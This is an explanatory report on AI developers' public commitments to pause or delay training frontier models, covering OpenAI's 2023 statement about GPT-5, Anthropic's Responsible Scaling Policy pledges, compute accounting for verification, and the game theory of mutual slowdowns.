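# Public commitments about training future frontier models and how they are verified

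## Training runs and what a promise about one can cover

AI developers sometimes tell the public that they are not training their next model, that they have paused a training run, or that they will start one only after a certain date or under certain conditions. Since 2023, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both said such things about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Such a statement is a training commitment if the company says it will not start, will delay or will stop some training. Whether the company keeps the commitment matters to governments, to rivals deciding whether to slow down themselves, and to anyone who thinks the next model may be dangerous, but nearly all the evidence of whether it has done so is on computers the company controls.

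### How a frontier model comes about

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. A training run is one continuous computation that adjusts these numbers, on one or more clusters of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages that overlap in practice: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a product, deployment, and later updates.

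The leading companies publish few details of each stage. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released nearly everything: data, code, training logs and 380 saved copies of the weights. The history of the largest model, which has about 379 billion weights, gives a fair idea of the sequence, though companies with far more chips may order the steps differently.

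The team began by training many tiny models to settle choices that would cost too much to get wrong later. To decide how much text the big model should process between weight updates, they trained models of three small sizes, with two settings for each size and nine learning rates for each setting. This one decision took up to 54 training runs, and the results led the team to halve the amount of text they had planned.

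Next came pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, which took most of the computation. The model went through 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in two phases. Between the phases, the team changed the mix of data, discarded the optimiser's state (the running record that steers each adjustment), reset the step counter to one, and continued from the same weights. Both phases were also interrupted. The team wound the run back to an earlier saved copy forty times, usually because the error measure had suddenly jumped. At one point they resumed from the same copy more than forty times before going back to an even earlier one, which allowed the run to continue.

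The team then put the model through four stages of "midtraining" on another 1.9 trillion tokens. This text was more carefully chosen, with more code, longer documents and records of AI agents at work. Next, the team made five copies of the model and gave each its own reinforcement learning (RL) run. In RL, a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards higher-scoring behaviour. One copy practised search, another practised using tools, and so on. Merging the five copies into one model took a few minutes. A last round of training on worked examples closed the remaining gaps. Post-training lasted 13.3 days in total, and the logs list eight runs for this one model.

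After training a model, a company may use it internally for some time before releasing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies these internal systems as the ones outsiders know least about. Release is a separate decision from training, and delaying a release is not the same as delaying training. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that his company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, but that model already existed.

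### When training starts

If a company says "we have not started training" about a run like that one, "started" could refer to the first small experiment, the first step of the main run, the second phase (when the step counter resets), midtraining, or the first RL run. Restarting from a saved copy is arguably a start too, which matters if a company has promised not to begin anything new but keeps repairing a run already under way.

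A promise that names a training stage can leave unclear what training it covers. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) write in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that frontier models now include a midtraining stage about which developers have published little. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. In K2-Horizon, midtraining used the same objective as pretraining, predicting the next token. A company that had promised only to hold off pretraining could therefore train an existing model on a trillion more tokens, call that midtraining, and have a defensible claim to have kept its promise.

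The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the start of a model's lifecycle at the "large pre-training run", which may come after smaller experimental ones. But the total computation counted for a powerful model includes some earlier work. Developers must count the computation used to generate private synthetic data (text that other models wrote for the purpose), including discarded samples. They may leave out exploratory research that helped only because people learned something from it. Both boundaries are reasonable, but a public promise usually specifies neither, and the gap between them can be large. The K2-Horizon models drew on about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and a developer that had promised to delay pretraining could produce all of that during the delay without breaking its promise.

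### Compute

Developers and regulators measure the size of a run by its compute, the amount of calculation it uses, in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The European Commission gives a simple formula for estimating it from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. U is always well below one because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

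Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each, at 40% utilisation. These are illustrative figures, not any company's, though the peak is close to that of NVIDIA's H100 chip, for which the Commission uses 989 trillion. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the cluster performs

100,000 × 86,400 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

The illustrative cluster would take about three days to pass 10^25 FLOP, the EU's legal threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk, and about 29 days to pass 10^26. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took roughly 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, estimated with a common rule of thumb (six operations per active weight per token). The cluster would do that much computation in about 15 hours.

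A cluster of this size can do a lot of training in a short time, so a promise needs exact dates. A promise about the size of a run means little without a rule for counting, because the total depends on whether it includes synthetic data, merged models and failed branches. Even with a rule, the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came mostly from larger pretraining runs, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more compute when the model runs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focused much of their analysis on limits to large pretraining runs, but still expected substantial danger to come from post-training or from the use of existing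 models. A company that stops pretraining can keep making its current model more capable.

### The parts of a commitment

A complete training commitment would specify the model or size of run it covers, the stage of training, the period it applies to, any conditions, who checks compliance, and what happens if the developer breaks it. Real commitments omit some of these details.

In a recent example, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". The key paragraph, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, specifies the stage, pretraining, and the period, from November to January. It identifies the model only as the next one, and Anthropic decides which model that is. Amodei wrote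 that the next generation would require a higher standard of alignment and security than the company then had, which is something like a condition, but the paragraph contains no test for whether Anthropic has reached that standard and mentions no checker or penalty.

When the public hears about a training commitment, the detail most likely to be lost is which stage of training it covers. The ABC News headline, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), used "training" for what was only pretraining. The LessWrong title called the delay a pause, which suggests a run already in progress. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026), reported more carefully that the change applied to the model's pretraining and not to all of Anthropic's research and development. Someone who saw only the ABC headline could reasonably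 have concluded that the company's training chips would sit idle until January, which Amodei had not said.

It also matters whether a developer is stating a present fact, a forecast or a promise, because people tend to hear all three as promises. "We are not training model X" states a present fact, and the company can start the run the next day without having lied or broken a promise. OpenAI's statement in 2023 that it was not training GPT-5 was of this kind. "We don't expect to start before the summer" is a forecast, which can turn out wrong without anyone being at fault. "We will not start before 1 June" is a promise, which the developer can break. None of these is a binding rule, meaning a duty in law or in an enforceable contract that the developer cannot withdraw alone and that carries a penalty.

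Verifying a conditional promise means checking whether the condition was met as well as whether the promise was kept. In the same November essay, Amodei rejected a halt to AI development, partly because he believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Because this condition depends on the company's own opinion, an outsider might one day see that Anthropic had not stopped, but could hardly establish that it had come to believe it should. Conditions about rivals, such as "we will slow down if the others do", depend instead on what other companies are doing with their computers, which the company making the promise may be no better able to observe than anyone else.

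### Proving that a run has not happened

A company that has completed a run can show the weights, the copies saved during training, the logs, and usually a product, but one that has not started a run has nothing equivalent to show. An empty directory could mean that there was no run or that someone moved the files. Even a finished model is easy to conceal. Shavit (2023) observed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that once a forbidden run has produced a model, its owner can copy the weights without anyone detecting it.

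Shavit, then at Harvard, described the problem as one between a Prover, who runs the chips and wants to show that it is following the rules, and a Verifier, who needs to know whether it is. He assumed that the Prover might gain from cheating but would cheat only if it could still appear compliant. In his scheme, the Prover shows that a forbidden run did not take place partly by showing which other runs did. Scher and Thiergart describe two general ways to rule out a forbidden run. The first is to show that the chips could not have done a large run, because they are too few, of the wrong type or switched off. The second, compute accounting, is to show that the chips spent so many of their hours on other work that too few remain for a violation. A frontier developer that is still serving customers and running experiments will mostly depend on compute accounting, since its chips are plainly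 capable of a large run and are not all switched off.

Long promises and low size limits are much harder to verify than short promises about very large runs, because they require more complete accounts of what the chips did. Over six weeks, the illustrative cluster's 100,000 chips provide about 101 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million, so a verifier who could confirm what the chips did for a third of the time would have ruled it out. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 7 million chip-hours, so the accounts must cover more than 93% of the total to exclude it. If the promise lasts a year, a 10^25 FLOP run would fit inside 0.8% of the cluster's time. A developer that gets more out of its chips than the verifier assumes can fit the run into an even smaller gap.

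The literal claim that a run has not *started* is even harder to verify. The first step of a run takes seconds, and no accounting can rule out a few seconds, or probably a few hours, of training on a cluster that runs thousands of jobs. A verifier can still put an upper limit on how far a secret run could have got. In the six-week example, accounts that left just 2% of chip-hours unexplained would leave room for about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the whole pretraining of the largest K2-Horizon model. That might be only an early fraction of the work for a leading company's next model, so the limit would still be useful.

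The alibi covers only the chips that the verifier knows about, which leaves out any compute the developer has not declared, whether in its own buildings or rented from someone else. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in circulation, and that governments might not be able to locate many of them. Scher and Thiergart add that a developer can increasingly spread one run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so a verifier cannot safely ignore small sites. Their main concern was cheating by states, which have more means and more places to hide hardware than a company under domestic law. With a company, the likelier problem is a workload in a declared data centre under an accurate but unhelpful label such as "research".

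### Why developers announce plans and keep them secret

Developers give safety as their reason for holding back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published two months before the delay was announced, Amodei (2026) argued that the whole industry should slow its capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and that commercial competition made those risks worse. Public pressure also plays a part. OpenAI made its GPT-5 statement weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

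The company benefits too, and Amodei is open about some of the benefits. In his November essay he describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract recruits, and sometimes customers and press coverage, until other companies copy them. Critics view the same incentives less kindly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors of a $30 trillion market. A leader does have less to lose than its competitors from a slowdown that everyone joins. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai read the company's safety initiatives as part of a long effort to strengthen its market position. These readings are compatible with sincerity, and motive is in any case weak evidence of whether a company will keep a promise. But the mixed motives do show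 that developers can gain from announcing a commitment whether or not they carry it out, which is a reason to want checks.

The same companies guard their training plans. Rivals could use a run's start date to estimate roughly when the next model would arrive, and its size to judge how much the company was investing in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says some secrecy is necessary to protect trade secrets, but that it leaves researchers and policymakers unable to study the most advanced systems properly. Secrecy also hinders verification, because the records that would show what a developer's chips were doing are the ones it least wants to share. One of the stronger checks that Scher and Thiergart discuss is to repeat part of a declared job elsewhere and see whether the result matches, which requires giving the checker the code and the model's design and weights.

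## OpenAI's 2023 statement that it was not training GPT-5

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, appeared in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months and asked that the pause be "public and verifiable". It also quoted OpenAI's earlier statement that independent review before training might one day be important, and said that time had come.

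The letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, and proposed only that governments impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one. Its limit was also hard to apply. The letter set the limit at systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's open letter calling for a pause* referred to models "larger than GPT-4", and a model can be larger without being more capable. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, and still had not done so two years later, according to *The $19.6 billion pivot* (Kahn, 2025). The institute made clear that it was not trying to stop all AI research or the use of models already on the market.

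### Altman's answers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 13 April by video at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He said an earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he added, according to Gizmodo. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that he also said at the event that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" and that these raised safety issues the letter had left out.

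A month later, on 16 May, Altman repeated the denial to a Senate subcommittee, this time under oath, as *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* notes. Senator Josh Hawley had asked whether he would pause development for six months or longer. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, a rush version that runs the reply together with Hawley's question, Altman says that OpenAI waited more than six months to deploy GPT-4 after training it. He then says, "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5," and adds that the company has no plans to do so in the next six months.

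Altman then rejected a fixed "calendar clock pause" in favor of audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He expected OpenAI to need a pause at some point (it did halt some training in 2026), but in May 2023 he saw nothing that would stop the company from training its next model. So he was not presenting the lack of a GPT-5 training run as a safety measure.

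The six months Altman had mentioned ran to 16 November. On 7 June, he told a conference in Delhi that OpenAI was "nowhere close to the start" and was still working on the new ideas it thought it needed, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI not training GPT-5 for now, will take a lot of time* (2023). Channel IAM reported that he also denied that the open letter had caused the delay. At OpenAI's developer conference in early November, he said the company had "a lot" to figure out before it could train a model it would call GPT-5, and needed more computing power, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman says today's AI will be "quaint" by next year* (2023).

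On 13 November, three days before the six months were up, the Financial Times published an interview in which Altman said OpenAI was working on GPT-5. Several outlets reported this, including SiliconANGLE in *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023). Altman distinguished working on the model from training it. In a passage quoted by Futurism, he said that predicting what GPT-5 could do was a guessing game "until we go train that model".

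OpenAI announced a run after another half-year, on 28 May 2024, when it mentioned in a notice about a new safety committee that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model" (OpenAI, 2024). It did not give the model's name, its size or the start date of the run. An Ars Technica article reposted by HITB, *OpenAI training its next major AI model, forms new safety committee* (2024), said that outsiders did not know whether the model was GPT-5 or a step beyond it. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. On the day of the GPT-5 release, Goldman (2025) complained in *GPT-5 is finally here. Can it put OpenAI back on top?* that journalists had received the documentation only 90 minutes earlier.

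### What he had and had not ruled out

Altman's statement was weak as a training commitment. He identified the model only by a product name, which OpenAI could give to any model it chose. He didn't specify a model size or a stage of training, and "some time" set no definite period. His Senate answer did give a period, but only as a description of the company's plans on 16 May. Nobody outside OpenAI had a right to verify either statement.

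The oath did carry something like a penalty, since knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. But a prosecutor would have needed to prove that Altman knew of a training run the company already regarded as GPT-5, and no public definition of GPT-5 existed. Hawley did not ask what OpenAI was training instead. He next asked about the risks of existing technology, then turned to the IBM witness. Later in the hearing, Senator Cory Booker said that there would be no pause and that no body existed to enforce one.

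OpenAI was training another model at about that time. The Information reported that in late 2022 OpenAI engineers had begun work on a model code-named Arrakis, which would let the company run ChatGPT more cheaply. *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model*, The Decoder's summary of that report, adds that training began in the spring of 2023. The design was partly sparse, meaning that it used only some of the network for any given input. It had done well in early tests, but the larger model performed poorly, and the leadership cancelled it after the team spent a month on adjustments. Because OpenAI wanted Arrakis to match GPT-4's abilities at a lower cost, training it did not contradict Altman's statement. It probably did not cross the letter's limit either, if "more powerful" is the test. It might have under the "larger" wording in the institute's FAQs,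 since a sparse model can have more weights than a dense one and still cost less to run.

Altman's statement also did not rule out further training of GPT-4. After Arrakis, researchers turned to a faster version of GPT-4, and in November OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo. In his MIT remark, Altman faulted the letter for overlooking what he was building on top of GPT-4, but he did not specify what that was. He plainly thought it mattered for safety.

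The statement also did not rule out preparing for GPT-5, for example by collecting data and running small experiments. The company had been working on GPT-5 since GPT-4 came out, according to a December 2024 Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*. If so, the work disclosed in the Financial Times interview in November 2023 was already under way when Altman spoke at MIT.

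### The Morgan Stanley note

Some evidence at the time pointed against Altman's statement. On 10 February 2023, two months before the MIT event, analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley sent clients a note about how much NVIDIA stood to earn from ChatGPT. "We think that GPT 5 is currently being trained on 25k GPUs," they wrote, as reported in *Analysts positive on NVIDIA's ChatGPT, AI opportunity* (Boughedda, 2023). They valued the GPUs, the chips used for training, at about $225 million, or $9,000 each. A newsletter, *The Memo* (2023), repeated the claim under the heading "GPT-5 is now training", which omitted the analysts' "we think".

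Even if the analysts had the number of chips right, that would not show what the chips were doing. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in 2022, so a cluster of that size was probably not still pretraining it. It could have been serving ChatGPT, refining GPT-4 before release, running experiments for Arrakis or training a successor. OpenAI and Microsoft, its investor and cloud supplier, held the records that would show which, and in the spring of 2023 no American law required either company to tell anyone about a training run.

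The two statements do not strictly conflict, because the analysts were describing February and Altman was describing April. NVIDIA's A100, a common training chip at the time, has a peak of about 312 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, 25,000 A100s would perform about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day, or roughly 1.7 × 10^25 in the 62 days between the note and the MIT event. That is enough for a large run to have started and either finished or failed before Altman said that none was under way.

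Altman's statement is still better evidence than the analysts' note. He knew whether OpenAI was training GPT-5 and repeated his denial under oath, while the analysts were making a hedged guess about hardware in a note on another subject. OpenAI also released nothing in 2023 that looks like the result of a GPT-5 run begun that February, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because a failed run leaves no product. The public learned about Arrakis, for example, only because people with knowledge of it talked to reporters.

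Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, sat next to Altman at the Senate hearing but could only speculate about why OpenAI was not training GPT-5. He later recalled, in *What if GPT-5 didn't meet expectations?*, that the denial had surprised him, since nearly everyone expected OpenAI to move on to GPT-5 as fast as possible. He considered whether the company lacked money, which seemed unlikely after it had raised $10 billion, or had realised how expensive such a model would be to train or run. Altman had offered a partial explanation at the same hearing, when he said that OpenAI was very short of GPUs. If the shortage meant OpenAI could not yet train GPT-5, the company gave up little by announcing that it was not doing so.

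### How Orion became GPT-4.5

*OpenAI GPT-5 is costing $500 Million per training run and still failing* (Griffin, 2025) gives the fullest account of what followed, though it repeats parts of the Wall Street Journal's article word for word and relies on the same unnamed insiders. OpenAI's GPT-5 project was called Orion internally. In mid-2023 the company started a training run, called Arrakis, that also tested a proposed design for Orion. It went slowly enough to suggest that a full-size run would take an extremely long time and therefore be very expensive.

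OpenAI spent the following months improving the design and looking for better data. Researchers did a few smaller runs in early 2024 to build confidence, and in May began a large one that they expected to last until November. During that run, they found the data was less varied than they had believed. They had already spent too much to start again, so they added new data as the run continued.

The timing of that run closely matches the May 2024 notice, although OpenAI did not say that its "next frontier model" was Orion. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5. In February 2025 Altman announced that the company would release it as GPT-4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that the technical paper published with the model stated that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", and that OpenAI deleted the line within hours. If the notice did refer to Orion, OpenAI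 called it a frontier model when announcing its training, then briefly said it was not one when releasing it nine months later.

Altman's literal words are consistent with all of this. No public account describes OpenAI training a model in 2023 that it intended to release as GPT-5. His forecast for the six months after the hearing also holds if the full-size run began in May 2024. But The Information described Arrakis as a cheaper GPT-4, and the later account describes it as a trial for GPT-5's design. It could easily have been both. Griffin calls the May 2024 run "another" large-scale run for Orion, which implies that there had been an earlier one. A senator who understood Altman to mean that OpenAI would do no large training run towards GPT-5 before mid-November may therefore have been misinformed. The evidence on both sides comes from Altman and unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not published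 the logs that could settle the question.

OpenAI may have come close to the pause that the letter requested, though its chief executive called the request "sort of silly". If Arrakis was no more capable than GPT-4 and OpenAI was training no other large model, the company went well over six months without training a system more powerful than GPT-4. Nobody outside the company could have confirmed this at the time, so it gave rivals no reason to slow down.

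### Why a product name is a poor limit

OpenAI had no set criteria for what counted as GPT-5. According to Griffin, executives decided largely on gut feeling whether a model was good enough for the name. Altman was open about how loose the label was. When asked about GPT-5 in a March 2024 interview, he spoke of a GPT-5-like model "called that, or not called that" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Suppose Altman had gone further in 2023 and promised not to train GPT-5 before 2025. OpenAI could still have trained Orion from May to November 2024, found the results disappointing, and kept its promise by calling the model GPT-4.5. If the run had gone well, OpenAI would presumably have called the model GPT-5 and broken the promise. Because compliance would have depended on a name the company chose after seeing the results, no verifier could have judged it during the run, even with full access to the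 data centre.

The start of GPT-5's training is even harder to date because the finished model combines OpenAI's GPT line with its reasoning models, which the company had developed as a separate series. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering. One could defensibly date the start to the Arrakis test, the Orion run, the first of the reasoning models or some later run.

A limit on capability, such as the letter's "more powerful than GPT-4", doesn't depend on a model's name and applies to every company, but developers find out how capable a model is only by training it. A limit on compute can apply before training starts. A promise not to start any run above a stated number of FLOP, with a rule for counting them, would have covered Orion under any name, and perhaps Arrakis too.

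When a company announces a training run, the public can notice if no model follows, a check that a denial doesn't allow. After the May 2024 notice, people expected a model and could see that it hadn't arrived. Microsoft had been hoping for Orion around the middle of 2024, and by the end of the year newspapers were reporting the delay. If OpenAI had trained a large model in 2023 after denying it, and the model had failed, the public might never have found out.

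## Promises to stop or slow down if a condition is met

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training under a stated condition, which went well beyond Altman's statement to the Senate four months earlier that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. The promise was part of the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Since then, people at Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed slowing down if rivals do the same, or at an agreed level of capability.

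### Anthropic's pledge to pause if its safeguards lagged

Anthropic's 2023 policy matched levels of model capability with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For example, if a model knew enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company was to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The October 2024 revision kept this "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to the company's changelog.

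Anthropic's pledge covered training as well as release, whatever the model was called. But Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached a level and whether the safeguards were adequate. It had also described only the lower levels in detail and left ASL-4 and above, meant for models several generations away, largely undefined, so the pledge was vaguest about the most dangerous models.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for some models in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. Its conditional pledge to pause apparently never stopped a training run. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes one developer pausing for safety while others continue, and says this had not yet happened.

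That version took effect on 24 February 2026 and separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could automate the work of a large research team, it recommends that all developers make a strong argument that their models would not make even users backed by the most powerful states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings. The company adds that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

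Anthropic's old policy required it to stop if safeguards were missing. The new policy instead requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be explicitly approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

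The new policy still includes two promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, based on the 2018–2024 rate.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.
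- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. This is arguably the most likely situation, and Anthropic cites it as its reason for changing the policy. Both promises also depend on what rivals have in development, and the company admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

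### The reasons for dropping it

In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) argued that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

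The company also said that American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company alone might find it impossible to achieve the safeguards for the higher levels. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which described the strictest of the report's security standards for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

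Semafor reported more bluntly that Anthropic had "dropped its pledge to pause development". One executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the new approach avoided tying the company "to the mast". That metaphor weakens the defence, because Ulysses had his crew tie him up knowing he would later want to get free, and a pledge to pause is useful for the same reason. If a company can withdraw the pledge once competition makes it hard to keep, rivals and governments can't rely on it.

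Anthropic's own account of 2023 also weakens its case. The company says it recognised then that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would be coordinating by the time those safeguards were needed. So it had foreseen the difficulty when it made the pledge, and it removed the pledge before reaching the levels where the difficulty would arise.

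The ambiguous thresholds are a better reason, because if Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had crossed one, no outside verifier could have held it to the promise. But that is a reason to define the thresholds more clearly, and it doesn't explain why the company removed the obligation to stop. In the company's favour, it announced the change openly and before it was in breach, which misled people less than keeping a pledge it privately no longer meant to honour would have.

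Anyone relying on the policy needs to know which version is in force. After the February version, Anthropic lists three more between April and the end of May 2026, and it issued version 3.4 on 8 July. That version's table of contents still includes the appendix on competitors. Under the February text, the board must approve any change after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the change by the day it takes effect, but nobody outside the company has a veto.

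### Why a company might not slow down alone

Anthropic described its difficulty as a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentives. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and each cell gives company A's payoff first and company B's second.

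| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

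Now suppose that the companies agree to slow down, that a verifier catches a cheat with probability p, and that a cheat who is caught pays a penalty L. Cheating on a partner who keeps the agreement yields 4 − pL on average, against 3 for complying. It stops paying when

4 − pL < 3, or pL > 1.

With a penalty of 2, the verifier must catch more than half of all cheats for cheating to lose on average. With a penalty of 10, catching one in ten brings cheating to the break-even point. If the penalty is 1 or less, cheating doesn't lose on average even if the verifier catches every cheat.

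The penalty can be a return to racing instead of a fine. If the honest company discovers the cheating and resumes racing early enough that both end up with 1, the cheat is 3 worse off than if it had gone undetected, and cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. This works only if detection is quick, because a company that learns of a secret training run after its rival has finished the model has little left to retaliate with.

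If the verifier falsely accuses honest companies with probability q, complying yields 3 − qL, and it is the better choice only if (p − q)L > 1. With a penalty of 2, a 60% chance of detection and no false accusations, complying is better because pL is 1.2. If there is also a 20% chance of a false accusation, (p − q)L is 0.8 and cheating is better. A verifier that can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a large research job might easily have a similar error rate.

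The example leaves out much of the real contest, which involves more than two companies, of unequal strength, in several countries. A leader that slows down may give up less than a follower would, or may lose its only advantage. Companies can also slow down by degrees and revise their choices each month. The example counts only the companies' payoffs, although much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who have no part in the decision.

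The most doubtful number is the 4, which is right only if a company would rather race alone than see everyone slow down. A company that sincerely feared the next generation of models might value racing alone at only 2. Since it values both companies slowing down at 3, it would slow down if it was sure the other would, and would race only if it expected the other to race. Companies like that need assurance about each other more than they need penalties. Much of the disagreement about conditional promises is about whether the companies making them are of this sort. Their public statements can't settle it, because a company whose true number was 4 would have good reason to talk as if it were 2.

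### Promises that depend on rivals

In June 2026, Anthropic described itself as the second sort of company. In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic Institute essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark discussed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. They wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point but that AI was already speeding up the company's work. Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May.

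Favaro and Clark argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. They wrote that if there were systems that let developers verify each other's conduct, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic said it expected to do this if both conditions were met, but did not promise to.

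The essay was more specific about what a real pause would require. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic supplied none of these details. It also didn't identify the rivals whose agreement it would need, and a condition that includes every Chinese laboratory near the frontier is much harder to meet than one limited to American companies.

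Favaro and Clark acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever carried on could inherit the lead. Countries had built verification systems for other technologies, as with the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but the infrastructure and trust had taken decades to develop. A single company could pause immediately, they wrote, but its pause would mostly change who was in front.

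Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was advocating a pause "but only if" laboratories in several countries agreed to it. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which studies internet policy, was sceptical of the premise and had published research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. If that research is right, the world gains much less from a slowdown, and the payoff of 3 in the example is too high.

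A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a much shorter statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement said that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole. Its only request was that the American government support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

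Signatories were therefore asking for the means to slow down, and could do so consistently while opposing a slowdown now. The statement doesn't call for a pause, set a limit on any model or commit any signatory's employer to anything. Some signatories wanted more than the statement asked for. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that no single participant was willing to leave. Both commented in a personal capacity.

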